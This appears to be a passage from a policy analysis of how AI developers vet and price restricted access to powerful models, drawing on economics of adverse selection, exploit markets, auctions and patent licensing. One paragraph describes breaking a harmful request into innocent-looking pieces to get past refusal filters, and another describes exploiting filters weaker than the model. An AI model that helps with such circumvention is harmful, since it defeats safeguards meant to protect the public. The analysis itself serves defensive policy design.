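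Anthropic has been slower to open access in biology. On 27 August 2026, it said its Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, and that biologists and chemists would have to use its Opus models for now. It had enrolled the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, that lets life scientists use Mythos-class models. A few days later, it said the programme would cover the advanced biology abilities of Mythos 5.1 and that enrolment would open soon. Neither announcement gave criteria like those for cybersecurity, so biologists could not tell from them what evidence to collect.

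In the same August announcement, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted seats to scientists. To qualify, the head of a laboratory had to verify their position at an academic or non-profit institution. Anthropic required more proof than this before it would lift the biology filters.

### Exclusion by region and ownership

Some applicants can't qualify no matter what they prove. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies controlled by owners in countries where it does not offer Claude, such as China. The ban applies wherever the company operates, and it covers any business more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. Before then, a Chinese parent company could buy access through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. Anthropic was concerned that the parent could be compelled by its government to share data or cooperate with the intelligence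 services.

Ownership is usually easier to check than intent, although a buyer can conceal it behind nominees. A rule based on ownership can also exclude trustworthy applicants. A Singaporean company that makes hospital software may have honest managers and excellent security and still be ineligible because of who holds its shares, however good its application is.

OpenAI does not approve Daybreak accounts in regions where the programme is unavailable. It was also tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions when it announced the hardware-key rule, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

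### The argument for checking people

Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that judging each question on its content, which would avoid this paperwork, is often not enough. His example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who wants to build a virus that escapes the immune system. A filter that sees only the text has to refuse both or answer both. A user's claim to work on vaccines doesn't solve this, because anyone can make it.

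Attackers can break a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. A model that would refuse to explain how to modify a virus to evade the immune system may well answer a series of textbook questions whose answers together explain the same thing.

Wybitul proposes sorting a model's answers into risk categories and requiring a credential for the sensitive ones. Basic biology would be open to everyone. Protocols for CRISPR gene editing might require an identity check, which he says costs under $2 per person. The question about surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. If a user lacked the required credential, the system would refuse and explain how to get the credential, or in doubtful cases answer and keep a more detailed record.

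Wybitul thinks that offering verification for questions that filters already refuse can only help honest users, who can either verify themselves or live with the refusal. Requiring verification for questions that models now answer is harder to justify, because it inconveniences people who previously had no trouble. He estimates that even a crude system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The burden would fall very unevenly, though. A hospital microbiologist might be asked to verify several times a day until she had her certificate, while a programmer would never notice the system.

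A company also needs a way to sort answers by risk. It could train a separate model for each level of access, which would be secure because most of the models would lack the sensitive knowledge, but it might have to maintain dozens. Wybitul also proposes confining each sensitive subject to its own module inside a single model, so that an attacker who disabled the module to avoid detection would lose the knowledge as well. This approach is still theoretical. The practical choice is a filter that checks the model's output, but filters are sometimes less capable than the model, and attackers can exploit the difference. Wybitul acknowledges that nobody has tested any of the three methods for sorting answers by risk.

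Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes are closest to the filter version, but they unlock a broad tier of work at once. A Calder Row tester who examines only hospital websites gets the same Red Team permissions as a colleague who attacks phone operating systems. Finer categories would give each of them less access to misuse, but would also mean more applications and more sorting mistakes.

The paper's argument does not fully support its title, and Wybitul calls the work a high-level proposal. Much depends on his claim that safety need not suffer, because companies can make verification strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. A malicious user who passes verification gets the full answer, which a blanket refusal would have withheld as long as the filter worked. Whether verification is worth that risk depends on how many malicious users pass and what they can do.

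### What a good check lets through

Suppose 10,000 people apply, 1% of them are malicious, and the checks catch 90% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuse 5% of the honest ones.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,415 | 585 | 10,000 |

The checks work well by most standards, cutting the malicious share from 1% of applicants to about 0.1% of approved buyers. Yet 495 of the 585 people refused, or about 85%, are honest. Honest applicants outnumber malicious ones so heavily that even a small error rate produces more wrongful refusals than correct ones. A seller would therefore be wrong to treat a refused applicant as a probable criminal, and has good reason to let people try again.

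Letting applicants reapply helps malicious ones too. If all 585 reapplied and the checks performed exactly as before, about 470 more honest applicants and nine more malicious ones would get in, nearly doubling the number of malicious buyers from 10 to 19. In practice, a seller could compare the new application with the old one, which should make a changed story easier to spot.

The seller could also make the checks stricter. If they caught 99% of malicious applicants but wrongly refused 20% of honest ones, one malicious applicant would get through the first round instead of ten, but 1,980 honest applicants would be refused instead of 495. That is 165 more honest applicants refused for each additional malicious one stopped. This tradeoff is terrible if the worst a malicious buyer could do is deface a few websites, but probably worthwhile if he could black out a city. This is a reasonable argument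 for tiers, with quick checks for Defense Access and slow ones for teams that attack power grids.

A real seller would struggle to fill in the table, because it learns that it approved a malicious buyer only if it catches the buyer, and it rarely finds out what the people it refused would have done. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse, and that they work alongside its other safeguards.

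### Privacy and missing credentials

Wybitul raises two objections to his own scheme. One is privacy, since the system links what people ask to who they are. A leak from a cybersecurity programme could reveal which companies and staff were investigating which weaknesses. He recommends clear privacy policies and tools such as Clio, an Anthropic system for studying how people use its models while protecting their privacy.

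Those measures can limit who looks at the records and how often, but they can't remove the link. Wybitul says a simple identity check is useful mainly because it deters people and gives investigators a trail to follow after an incident. That works only if somebody can trace a request back to a person. An applicant who objects to this on principle will have to use a model with the ordinary filters.

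His other objection is that some legitimate researchers can't get the right certificate because the schemes that issue it don't exist everywhere. He suggests that companies work with regional authorities and, in the meantime, approve such people by hand. Anthropic's list for smaller testing firms partly addresses this by letting Calder Row do without an accreditation, but the firm still needs two certified testers. A self-taught researcher with years of published work can't apply as an individual for either Red Team Access or OpenAI's Red tier.

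Self-taught testers who form a company have one cheap way to prove its record. They could find and report a real flaw in somebody's software, because a recent CVE credit in the firm's own name counts as sufficient evidence. Biologists have no obvious equivalent. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is open only to laboratories at American universities, so a laboratory in Nairobi would need an Enterprise or Business agreement before it could ask for access.

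## Does selling to the highest payer select dangerous buyers?

Selling to the highest payer could select dangerous buyers, because some of the people willing to pay the most for an expert hacking tool are criminals and hostile governments. A seller could avoid much of the delay and paperwork of vetting by raising the price until demand matched the available computing power. Economists often recommend this for scarce goods because the goods then go to the people who value them most, as measured by what they are willing to pay.

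Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets buyers bid for access. The question still matters because a developer short of chips gives up revenue whenever it serves a volunteer project ahead of a bank.

### Why a higher price can attract worse customers

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how hidden information can ruin a market, with used cars as his main example. An owner knows whether her car is a lemon (a bad one) but a buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from nothing to $2,000, and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. At a price of $1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than $1,000 to them will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000. The same thing happens at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though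 buyers value every one of them more than its owner does.

The buyer of model access has the hidden information, whereas with cars the seller has it, so Akerlof's example of medical insurance is a closer match. He argued that people over 65 had such trouble buying insurance because charging more to cover their higher risk drives away the healthiest customers first and leaves those who are surest they will need treatment. The average applicant gets sicker as the price rises, and there may be no price at which the insurer breaks even.

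*Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981) found the same problem in lending. Suppose a bank lends $100 each to equal numbers of safe and risky businesses, which it can't tell apart. A safe business is certain to turn the $100 into $130. A risky one has an 80% chance of turning it into $162.50 and a 20% chance of losing everything, so it also ends up with $130 on average. At 25% interest, both kinds borrow, and the bank gets back an average of $112.50 per loan. At 35%, a safe business would owe $135 but have only $130, so it stops borrowing. Only risky businesses still borrow, and because one in five of them fails, the bank gets back an average of $108 per loan.

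The bank may therefore prefer the lower rate even when it has more applicants than money to lend. Stiglitz and Weiss showed that it may turn down some applicants who look exactly like the ones it accepts, and would still refuse them if they offered to pay more. Willingness to pay 35% suggests that the borrower doesn't expect to repay.

### Where the comparison fails

A developer, like a bank, often can't tell what kind of customer it has. If two security-testing firms have the same certificates but one intends to rob its targets, the developer will charge both the same price. If the dishonest firm expects to make more money from the model, it will keep buying after a price increase drives the honest one away.

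But risky borrowers accept a high rate for a reason that doesn't apply to most AI customers. A borrower whose project fails can't repay, so a higher rate costs him money only if the project succeeds. An attacker who buys tokens pays for them whether or not the attack works. The result for loans also depends on the type of contract, and *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing* (Stiglitz, 1995) notes that rationing disappears from the 1981 model if businesses sell shares instead of borrowing. A developer therefore can't assume that dangerous customers will pay more, because they will do so only if an attack is worth more to them than defence is to other customers.

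The closest AI equivalent to the risky borrower is a criminal who pays with a stolen card or from a hacked company account. Because the money isn't his, he will accept any price the card or account can cover. Raising the price within that limit excludes honest customers but not him.

Another difference is that a bank loses money when its borrowers fail to repay, which gives it a selfish reason to stop raising its interest rate. An attacker pays the developer in full, and most of the loss falls on the attacker's victims. The developer may fear lawsuits, regulators or bad publicity, but its sales figures would look healthy even as more of its customers were dangerous.

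Stiglitz and Weiss also found a form of moral hazard, in which a higher interest rate leads a business to switch from a safe project to a risky one. This applies less to a flat access fee. A security firm that has paid $250,000 has spent the same amount however it uses the model, so the fee doesn't change which use is most profitable. A price per token does affect the choice, because when it rises, customers first drop their least valuable tasks, such as a routine scan of old code. The more valuable tasks they keep may or may not be harmful.

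### A model of who buys

In most markets, the cost of serving customers depends on the seller's technology and has little to do with who the customers are. Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*, explain that insurance is different because a customer's risk affects both what she would pay and what she costs the insurer. They call such markets selection markets, and suggest in a later review that researchers could use the same approach outside insurance and credit.

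No published study appears to measure whether customers who pay more for AI access are more likely to misuse it. The analysis below applies the standard theory to model access, and the numbers in the example are invented.

Each potential buyer has a private value v, the most it would pay, and an expected harm h, the average loss it would cause to other people. It buys if v is at least the price p. The average harm among buyers is

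H(p) = E[h | v ≥ p]

where E means the average and the part after the bar restricts it to people who buy. A small price rise drives out the marginal buyers, who valued access at almost exactly the old price. Average harm rises exactly when those marginal buyers are less harmful than the average buyer. Similarly, if a weak student leaves a class, the average mark goes up, although nobody who stayed has learned anything.

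The same condition appears in the formula for how fast average harm changes with price. Let Q(p) be the share of potential buyers who buy at price p, f(p) the density of people whose value is exactly p, and m(p) the average harm of those people. Then

H′(p) = [f(p) / Q(p)] × [H(p) − m(p)]

The first bracket is positive wherever there are marginal buyers, so the sign depends on the second bracket, which is positive when marginal buyers do less harm than the average.

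Suppose 100 organisations want access. Sixty are defenders, such as small hospitals, that would each pay up to $50,000. Thirty are larger defenders that would each pay up to $250,000. The other ten are attackers, but the seller cannot tell which. The table shows what happens at different prices if each attacker would pay $300,000, and if each would pay only $100,000.

| Most an attacker would pay | Price | Buyers | Revenue | Attackers among the buyers |
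|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $50,000 | 100 | $5 million | 10 (10%) |
| $300,000 | $250,000 | 40 | $10 million | 10 (25%) |
| $300,000 | $300,000 | 10 | $3 million | 10 (100%) |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | 100 | $5 million | 10 (10%) |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | 40 | $4 million | 10 (25%) |
| $100,000 | $250,000 | 30 | $7.5 million | 0 |

With rich attackers, a seller maximizes revenue by charging $250,000, which doubles its income but raises attackers' share of its customers from a tenth to a quarter. With poorer attackers, $250,000 still brings in the most revenue, and it excludes all ten of them. A smaller increase, from $50,000 to $100,000, raises even the poorer attackers' share, because the small defenders leave first.

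The number of attackers in the table never goes up. If there are enough seats for everyone who will pay, a higher price can't bring in an attacker who wasn't already willing to buy. The rise from 10% to 25% therefore doesn't mean more attacks. It matters for a seller with a limited number of seats, or one that judges its customers by the average.

A higher price can still hurt outsiders by pricing out buyers who would have protected them. Suppose each of the 60 small defenders would have prevented $100,000 of losses to outsiders, such as patients whose records would otherwise be exposed. When the price rises from $50,000 to $250,000, the seller gains $5 million and outsiders lose $6 million of protection, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

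### Posted prices and auctioned seats

When seats are limited, the number of attackers admitted depends on how the seller allocates the seats. Suppose the seller has computing power for only ten customers, and each attacker would pay up to $300,000. The seller could charge $50,000 and draw ten names at random from the 100 applicants. It would earn $500,000 and admit one attacker on average. If it held the same lottery at $250,000, 40 organisations would enter, and it would earn $2.5 million and admit 2.5 attackers on average.

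An auction would sell all ten seats to attackers. If the price rises until only ten bidders remain, the small defenders drop out at $50,000 and the bidding stops when the large ones drop out at $250,000. The seller earns about $2.5 million, the same as from the lottery at $250,000, but with four times as many attackers. Sealed bids could raise up to $3 million if every attacker bid the full amount it was willing to pay. In this example, replacing a high posted price with an auction makes the sale much more dangerous for little extra revenue.

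If the attackers would pay only $100,000, the auction is safe because large defenders win every seat, but the 60 small defenders are still shut out.

Real attackers differ from each other. Suppose nine of the ten are ordinary criminals who would pay $100,000, and the other is a state-backed group that would pay $5 million. A price of $250,000 excludes the nine criminals and leaves 31 buyers, only one of which is an attacker. But the state-backed group may be able to do more damage than the nine criminals combined. It would also win a seat in a ten-seat auction, no matter how many hospitals and banks bid.

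### What attackers can pay

The prices of zero-day exploits are some of the best public evidence on attackers' budgets. These exploits use flaws that the software's developer doesn't yet know about. Someone who finds such a flaw can report it for a bug bounty or sell an exploit to a broker, who typically resells it to a government agency or private organisation without telling the developer.

Brokers advertise much higher prices for exploits than software companies do. According to *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Apple raised its top bounty to $2 million in 2025. The year before, the broker Crowdfense had listed $7 million for an iPhone exploit, $5 million for Android, and $9 million for one that arrives by text message and requires no action from the victim. ForkLog attributes the high prices partly to new brokers with more money, and partly to faster updates by Apple and Google, which shorten an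 exploit's useful life. CPO Magazine's *Russian Firm Looks to Corner the Market on Mobile Zero-Day Exploits* describes an offer of up to $20 million from the Russian broker Operation Zero. Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025) reports the same top price from a company in the United Arab Emirates that had opened the month the article was published.

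The evidence that attackers outbid defenders by as much as ten to one is weaker than it looks, because most of these figures are offers and nobody has confirmed a sale at those prices. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks a broker's price list well below court records or reporting with named sources. One of its better-supported figures is $900,000 for the security firm Azimuth's work in the San Bernardino case, where the FBI wanted to get into a dead gunman's iPhone. CPO Magazine reports that Operation Zero's offer started at $200,000, and that particularly good mobile exploits generally sold for $1 million to $3 million.

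An offer may also reveal little about who is making it. IRIS C2, a company in Virginia, advertised million-dollar payouts for exploits. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that it was run by two convicted felons whose earlier ventures included fake intelligence companies. An AI developer that took a large bid as a sign of a serious customer could make the same mistake as a researcher who trusted that advertisement.

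Bounties and broker prices also cover different things. Apple pays for a report so that it can repair the flaw, while a broker's customer pays for a working attack and for secrecy. Apple also only has to offer enough to persuade people to report flaws, which could be far less than it would lose if someone exploited them. A company might offer $2 million for a report of a flaw that would cost it $50 million if exploited.

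Operation Zero supports the worry that the highest payers are dangerous buyers. The US sanctioned the broker in February 2026. SecurityWeek's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports that, according to the State Department, it acquired eight exploits that an executive had stolen from an American defence contractor. The Record's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker for buying cyber tools* reports that the broker explicitly marketed its products to foreign intelligence agencies and to customers outside NATO countries. According to SecurityWeek, its owner claimed that rival brokers probably pay more than their public lists show. If so, his $20 million offer was less unusual than it seemed.

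State buyers are also hard to distinguish from criminal ones. Komersant Ukrainian's *Washington slaps sanctions on Russian hackers* reports that the same sanctions covered two people linked to Trickbot, a Russian cybercrime group. They also covered a company called Advance Security Solutions, which has nearly the same name as the broker in the Emirates.

An ordinary business could afford the prices further down the market. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) found sellers on the dark web asking $105,000 for an exploit for WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, and $200,000 for an exploit for Microsoft's Exchange email server. Any actual sales may have been for less. *What Is a Bug Worth?* also cites an American indictment of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, that put the price of a compromised email account at $10,000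 to $75,000. At those prices, a contractor with no other costs would have to break into between four and 25 accounts to recover a $250,000 access fee.

Large defenders can match such sums. Anthropic's free credits for Project Glasswing averaged about $2 million per organisation, ten times the asking price of that Exchange exploit. A bank willing to spend that much on access could easily outbid a buyer of dark-web exploits. It might still lose to a foreign intelligence agency, which doesn't need to make a profit.

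The evidence therefore best fits the mixed case, in which many attackers have less to spend than a large company and a few have more. Small defenders, including many open-source maintainers, have less to spend than either group of attackers.

Exploit prices can also overstate what an attacker would pay for access. A criminal who could do nearly the same work with a freely downloadable model would pay only for the improvement. If an attack would earn him $300,000 with Mythos and $280,000 with the free model, Mythos is worth $20,000 to him. But an attacker whose plan works only with the strongest model might pay most of what he expected to steal.

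### Cheap tokens and expensive defence

Current token prices would not exclude many attackers. Pixee's *A $500K Exploit, Found for $25. Then Weaponized in 72 Hours* (2026) reports that an AI found a serious flaw in WordPress for about $25 of computing. Pixee, a security vendor, values the exploit at $500,000. That figure is only a valuation, and the $25 covers one successful search, leaving out whatever people spent on searches that found nothing.

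If the true cost were 100 times higher, or $2,500, the search would still be a bargain for anyone who could sell the result for even a tenth of Pixee's valuation. A developer would have to raise its token prices enormously to deter such a buyer.

The increase would strain defenders much sooner than attackers. An attacker can stop after finding one useful flaw, but a defender has to search all of its software and search again when the software changes. If a hospital group spends $100,000 a year scanning its systems, a hundredfold price rise would increase that to $10 million, while the cost of the attacker's successful search would go from $25 to $2,500. Raising the price per token is therefore a particularly bad way to keep attackers out. A flat entry fee doesn't grow with the amount of searching, though small defenders may be unable to pay it.

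### Evidence from insurance and lending

Tests for adverse selection in insurance have had mixed results. Einav and Finkelstein report that people who buy more cover cost the insurer more in some markets and less in others. They call the second pattern advantageous selection. For example, cautious people are more likely to buy long-term care insurance and less likely to need a nursing home.

Something similar could happen with AI access. A bank that would pay millions for Mythos may also have a compliance department, monitor its staff and fear its regulator. If the highest payers are careful organisations like this, raising the price would improve the mix of customers.

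*Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) reports a field experiment in lending that separated the kinds of people who borrow from how they behave afterwards. A lender varied the interest rate in its letters to potential customers. People who accepted then learned the rate they would actually pay, which could be different. Two customers could therefore accept different offers and end up with the same loan. If the one who accepted the higher rate was more likely to default, the cause was probably selection, since both owed the same amount. The experiment found evidence of moral hazard and weaker evidence of adverse selection. The paper estimates that the two together caused roughly 7% to 16% of defaults.

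A developer could run a similar test by inviting applicants at different prices and then charging the same amount to everyone who accepted. Comparing big spenders with small ones would be much less informative, because someone who sends a million requests will probably set off more alarms than someone who sends ten. The test would still count only the misuse that the developer caught, and serious misuse is probably so rare that the developer would learn very little from a few hundred customers. The developer would also have to admit some applicants it might otherwise have refused, or limit the test to people who had already passed its checks.

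### Vetting before price

The simplest remedy is to decide who may buy before discussing price. Suppose the seller vets the 100 organisations with checks that catch 90% of attackers and wrongly refuse 5% of defenders. On average, one attacker and about 86 defenders remain. If the seller then sells ten seats by lottery at a price of $50,000, the attacker has about a one-in-nine chance of getting one.

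If the seller auctions the ten seats instead, and the remaining attacker would pay $300,000, the attacker wins a seat every time. Vetting followed by an auction then admits one attacker, as many as a lottery with no vetting admits on average. A seller that uses fallible checks should be careful about letting approved buyers compete on price, because an auction favors any rich attackers the checks missed.

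A seller would have far fewer organisations to vet if it held the auction first and checked only the winners. With the same checks, it would refuse about nine of the ten attackers and offer their seats to the next-highest bidders. But each refusal would mean turning down a customer that had already promised $250,000, so the reviewers would be under pressure to find a reason to say yes. Their job would be easier if they didn't know what an applicant had offered.

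Insurers found cheaper ways to screen. Akerlof quoted a textbook saying that companies were likely to take a second look at people who applied for health insurance without first being approached by an agent. He also noted that insurance sold through employers selects healthy people, because most jobs require reasonable health. Anthropic's first invitations to Glasswing and its organisation-only tiers resemble these two practices. They also share a drawback. Akerlof pointed out that insurance became hardest to get for the people who needed it most, and a freelance tester with no employer is in a similar position.

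### Discounts and subsidies

Once a seller can identify small defenders, it can charge them less. Suppose it charges 60 of them $50,000 each and everyone else $250,000. Its revenue rises from $10 million to $13 million, and attackers fall back to 10% of buyers. Even if all ten attackers pass as small defenders and get the discount, the seller earns $11 million. A seller with spare capacity can therefore keep its small customers without losing revenue.

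The discount helps useful people who would otherwise be excluded, but it doesn't keep out attackers, so sellers still have to vet buyers. Some open-source maintainers can't pay even the discounted price, which is one reason to give them free credits.

Subsidies are less effective in an auction. A defender with $50,000 needs a subsidy of more than $250,000 to outbid an attacker offering $300,000, and the attacker can raise its bid if it has the money. It would be simpler to reserve some seats for approved defenders and not allocate them by price.

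### Deposits and entry fees

A deposit large enough to deter attackers could also exclude honest buyers, although it seems a neater solution because they get it back. Suppose access costs $50,000, an attacker would gain $300,000 from it, and the seller catches half of all attackers. If attackers keep what they have stolen even when caught, each is $250,000 ahead after paying for access. Because an attacker has a 50% chance of losing the deposit, the deposit has to exceed $500,000 to make the attack unprofitable, and few open-source maintainers could put up that much.

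Stiglitz and Weiss found a related problem with collateral, the property a lender can take if a borrower doesn't repay. Asking for more collateral increases what the bank can expect to recover from any particular borrower. But it also favours wealthy borrowers, who tend to be more willing to take risks, and this can lower the bank's overall return. Their argument is about risky investments and doesn't carry over directly to crime. Still, banks, governments and successful criminal gangs can all afford a $500,000 deposit, and a gang that pays with stolen money has little to lose.

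A deposit scheme also needs a fair way to decide who forfeits their deposit. Filters sometimes flag legitimate security work, so an honest tester would risk losing $500,000 over a false alarm. If the developer kept the money, it would profit from accusing its customers, so an independent body would have to hold the deposits and judge disputes.

Price works much better as a screen against people who need many accounts, such as those who copy models by distillation, than against a single patient attacker, who needs only one. With a $100 fee per account, an honest customer would pay $100, while someone who opened 5,000 accounts would pay $500,000.

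## How does harm to outsiders change the licensing problem?

A developer selling restricted access to an AI model has to decide how many licences to sell, to whom, and at what price. Patent owners who license an invention make the same decisions, and economists have studied the patent case for decades. Their work already covers buyers whose purchases hurt somebody else, but the people hurt are nearly always competitors of the buyer or the seller.

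### How a patent owner chooses

Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *How to License Intangible Property*, studied a research laboratory that sells to companies that compete with one another. What one company will pay depends on whether its rivals get a licence too, so simply posting a price isn't the most profitable way to sell. Suppose two manufacturers could use a patented process that cuts their costs. With invented figures, in millions of dollars over the life of the patent, the possible outcomes are:

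| Licences sold | Profit with a licence | Profit without one | Most the laboratory can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 each | 0 |
| One, by auction | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Two | 11 each | – | 14 |

If the laboratory offered a licence to one manufacturer and promised not to approach the other, the first would pay up to $10 million, the difference between 20 and 10. In an auction, each manufacturer will bid up to $16 million, because the loser ends up with only $4 million once its rival can undercut it. Creane's *Socially excessive dissemination of patent licenses* explains that auctions bring in more because a company that doesn't win knows that another will. Selling to both would bring in only $7 million from each. The laboratory therefore sells one licence, and customers miss out on the lower prices that two low-cost producers would have offered.

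Katz and Shapiro concluded that sellers typically spread an innovation too little. Creane shows that they can also spread it too widely when it is expensive to install. In the example, the winner gains $10 million but its rival loses $6 million, so the industry gains only $4 million. If installation costs $7 million and customers save $2 million, society is $1 million worse off. Yet a manufacturer would bid up to $9 million for the licence, because winning brings it $3 million after installation and avoids the $6 million loss it would suffer if its rival won.

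An owner that also makes the product has more to lose from licensing, because each licensee becomes a competitor. Arora and Fosfuri (1999), in *Licensing the Market for Technology*, call the fees that the owner collects the revenue effect, and the profit it loses to the new competitor the rent dissipation effect. Suppose a company alone in a market earns $36 million, but two companies earn $16 million each. If the monopolist licensed a newcomer and took all of the newcomer's profit as a fee, it would have $32 million instead of $36 million, so it would refuse to license.

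Two companies with rival technologies behave differently. If one of them licenses a newcomer, it earns $9 million itself and $9 million in fees, for a total of $18 million, up from $16 million. The other owner loses $7 million, but the licensor has no reason to care. The other owner then has the same incentive to license, and once both have done so, each earns about $11.5 million.

An AI developer that turns down a doubtful customer loses the fee, and the customer may still buy a similar model elsewhere. Arora and Fosfuri found that companies license more when their products are closer substitutes, which suggests that developers will find it harder to turn such customers down as rival models become more alike.

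Patent owners also have to set terms without knowing what the invention is worth to the buyer. Beggs (1992), in *The licensing of patents under asymmetric information*, analysed a buyer that knows the value and makes the seller an offer. According to Sen and Bhattacharya (2016), in *Technology Licensing between Rival Firms in Presence of Asymmetric Information*, Beggs found that royalties can make a deal possible where a fixed fee fails. A buyer that says an invention is worth little to it may only be bargaining. The claim is more believable if the buyer agrees to pay for every unit it sells, because that would be expensive for a buyer that expected to sell millions. Sen and Bhattacharya cite figures from the 1980s in which 39% of licences used royalties alone, 13% used fixed fees alone, and 46% combined the two.

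Token prices work like a royalty, since a customer who uses the model more pays more. But the price doesn't rise with the harm a customer causes, so an attacker who finds one valuable flaw after a short search pays very little, however much damage he does with it.

In ordinary licensing, the people harmed are mostly competitors who lose sales, and their customers usually gain from lower prices. Economists call such losses pecuniary externalities, and governments generally allow them because forbidding them would prevent businesses from competing. But if someone uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, patients are harmed and no customer gains from lower prices.

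### Collecting money from people who fear a sale

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies a seller whose potential buyers care who else might get the item. Its main example is Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil after the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the old missiles, but they feared that Ukraine would sell them, or the nuclear material in them, to someone else. In 1994 the United States gave Ukraine $350 million in economic aid and $350 million towards dismantling the weapons, and President Clinton added a further $200 million. Russia reportedly cancelled about $900 million of debt. Ukraine got this without selling a missile, and avoided the cost of maintaining the arsenal, which one estimate put at over $5 billion a year.

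In the model, buyer i values the item at πᵢ, and buyer j loses αᵢⱼ if i gets it. The seller invites everyone to take part. If j refuses, the seller gives the item to whichever buyer would hurt j the most. Let wⱼ be that worst loss. Buyer j will pay up to wⱼ to avoid it, and the most the seller can collect from everyone is

R = Σ wᵢ + max{0, maxᵢ (πᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ)}

The first term is what buyers pay out of fear. The second is the value of the best possible sale after subtracting the winner's harm to the other buyers. If every possible sale would do more harm than good, the second term is zero, and the seller keeps the item but still collects what buyers pay out of fear.

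The threat works because nobody can avoid the consequences by staying out of the sale. The seller must also know what everyone stands to gain or lose, and convince them that it would carry out the threat. The buyers would do better if they all refused to take part, because the seller would then keep the item and nobody would pay. But the boycott wouldn't hold, because any buyer who broke it alone would get the item for slightly less than it was worth to them.

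### An auction with a victim outside the room

Suppose A and B are bidding for a single item, with all figures in millions of dollars. A values it at 10. B values it at 6 but loses 8 if A gets it, so B is 14 better off owning the item than if A owns it. In an ordinary rising auction, B will bid up to 14, so A drops out at 10 and B wins. B loses 4 by paying 10 for something worth 6, but would have lost 8 if A had won.

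C isn't part of the auction but loses 20 if B wins. The table leaves out the price because the seller receives whatever the winner pays.

| Who gets the item | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −8 | 0 | +2 |
| B | 0 | +6 | −20 | −14 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The auction produces the worst of the three outcomes. B's bid reflects its fear of A winning but not C's loss, and neither A nor the seller has a reason to mention C. A more sophisticated seller that applied the method of Jehiel and colleagues to A and B alone would do no better. It would threaten to sell to A, collect the full 14 from B, and still give B the item.

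If C can take part, the formula leads to a sale to A. A pays 10, C pays 20 to keep the item away from B, and B pays nothing but loses 8. The seller collects 30, and everyone together is 2 better off than with no sale. However, C is 20 worse off, just as it would be if B had won. If C had stood to lose 40, the seller would have collected 50. A seller who can charge outsiders to avoid harm therefore profits from inventing something that could harm them more.

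Most outsiders couldn't take part anyway. If C is a group of 200,000 hospital patients who would lose $100 each, few of them would know about the sale, and those who did would prefer that somebody else paid. The United States and Russia could pay Ukraine because they were two governments that knew about the missiles and had large budgets.

Jehiel and colleagues also considered buyers who have private knowledge of the harm they would do. If asked about it, every buyer will give whatever answer improves its chances. They proved that if two buyers value the item equally, no design of the sale can give the more harmful one a lower chance of winning. The seller can act only on the average harm it expects from buyers with that valuation, so it may sell to an unusually harmful one when it would be better not to sell at all. A developer therefore needs due diligence to gather evidence about harm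 from sources other than the bids.

Inspection can help when the hidden facts already exist. In the model of Sen and Bhattacharya, the seller doesn't know the buyer's production costs, and the buyer always agrees to an inspection, whatever those costs are. The seller can then make deals it would otherwise have avoided. A developer can similarly inspect a security firm's login system, but not what the firm intends to do next month.

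Bidders' fear of each other does make a profit-seeking seller more cautious. Jehiel and colleagues give an example with two buyers whose values, and the harm they would do to each other, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The seller sells only if a buyer values the item at 0.75 or more, compared with 0.5 if there were no harm, so it makes a sale about 44% of the time instead of 75%. But it holds back only because the bidders pay it to. Even a buyer with no chance of winning pays 0.375. If the same harm fell on people who couldn't bid, the seller would again sell 75% of the time.

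### When many buyers can have access

Jehiel and colleagues modeled the sale of a single item, such as a nuclear missile, but a developer can sell access to thousands of customers if it has enough chips. In the example, it could sell to both A and B. B would then have no reason to bid 14, because buying access wouldn't stop A from buying it too. The developer could charge A 10 and B 6, for a total of 16.

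The harms also add up. B still loses 8, unless its own access protects it from A, and C still loses 20, so the total is −12. The developer should judge each buyer separately, approving A because that sale adds 2 to the total and refusing B because that sale subtracts 14. Unlike a missile seller, the developer doesn't have to choose between them, and making them compete doesn't help outsiders.

Refusing a buyer can also do harm. In the missile example, everybody's payoff is zero if the seller keeps the item, but this doesn't describe model access well if attackers can already buy, steal or download something nearly as good. If a supplier of hospital software is refused access or can't afford it, patients stay exposed to those attackers. The patients are unlikely to pay for the supplier's access themselves. As Jehiel and colleagues note, people who benefit from another buyer's purchase have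 an incentive to let somebody else pay for it.

A promise not to sell is also worth less when developers compete. If B couldn't get equivalent access elsewhere, C would pay 20 for a promise not to sell to B. If B has a 50% chance of getting it from another company, the promise is worth only 10. Ukraine could dismantle its missiles, but a developer that deletes a model can't stop its rivals from training a similar one.

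### Would companies pay for an early look?

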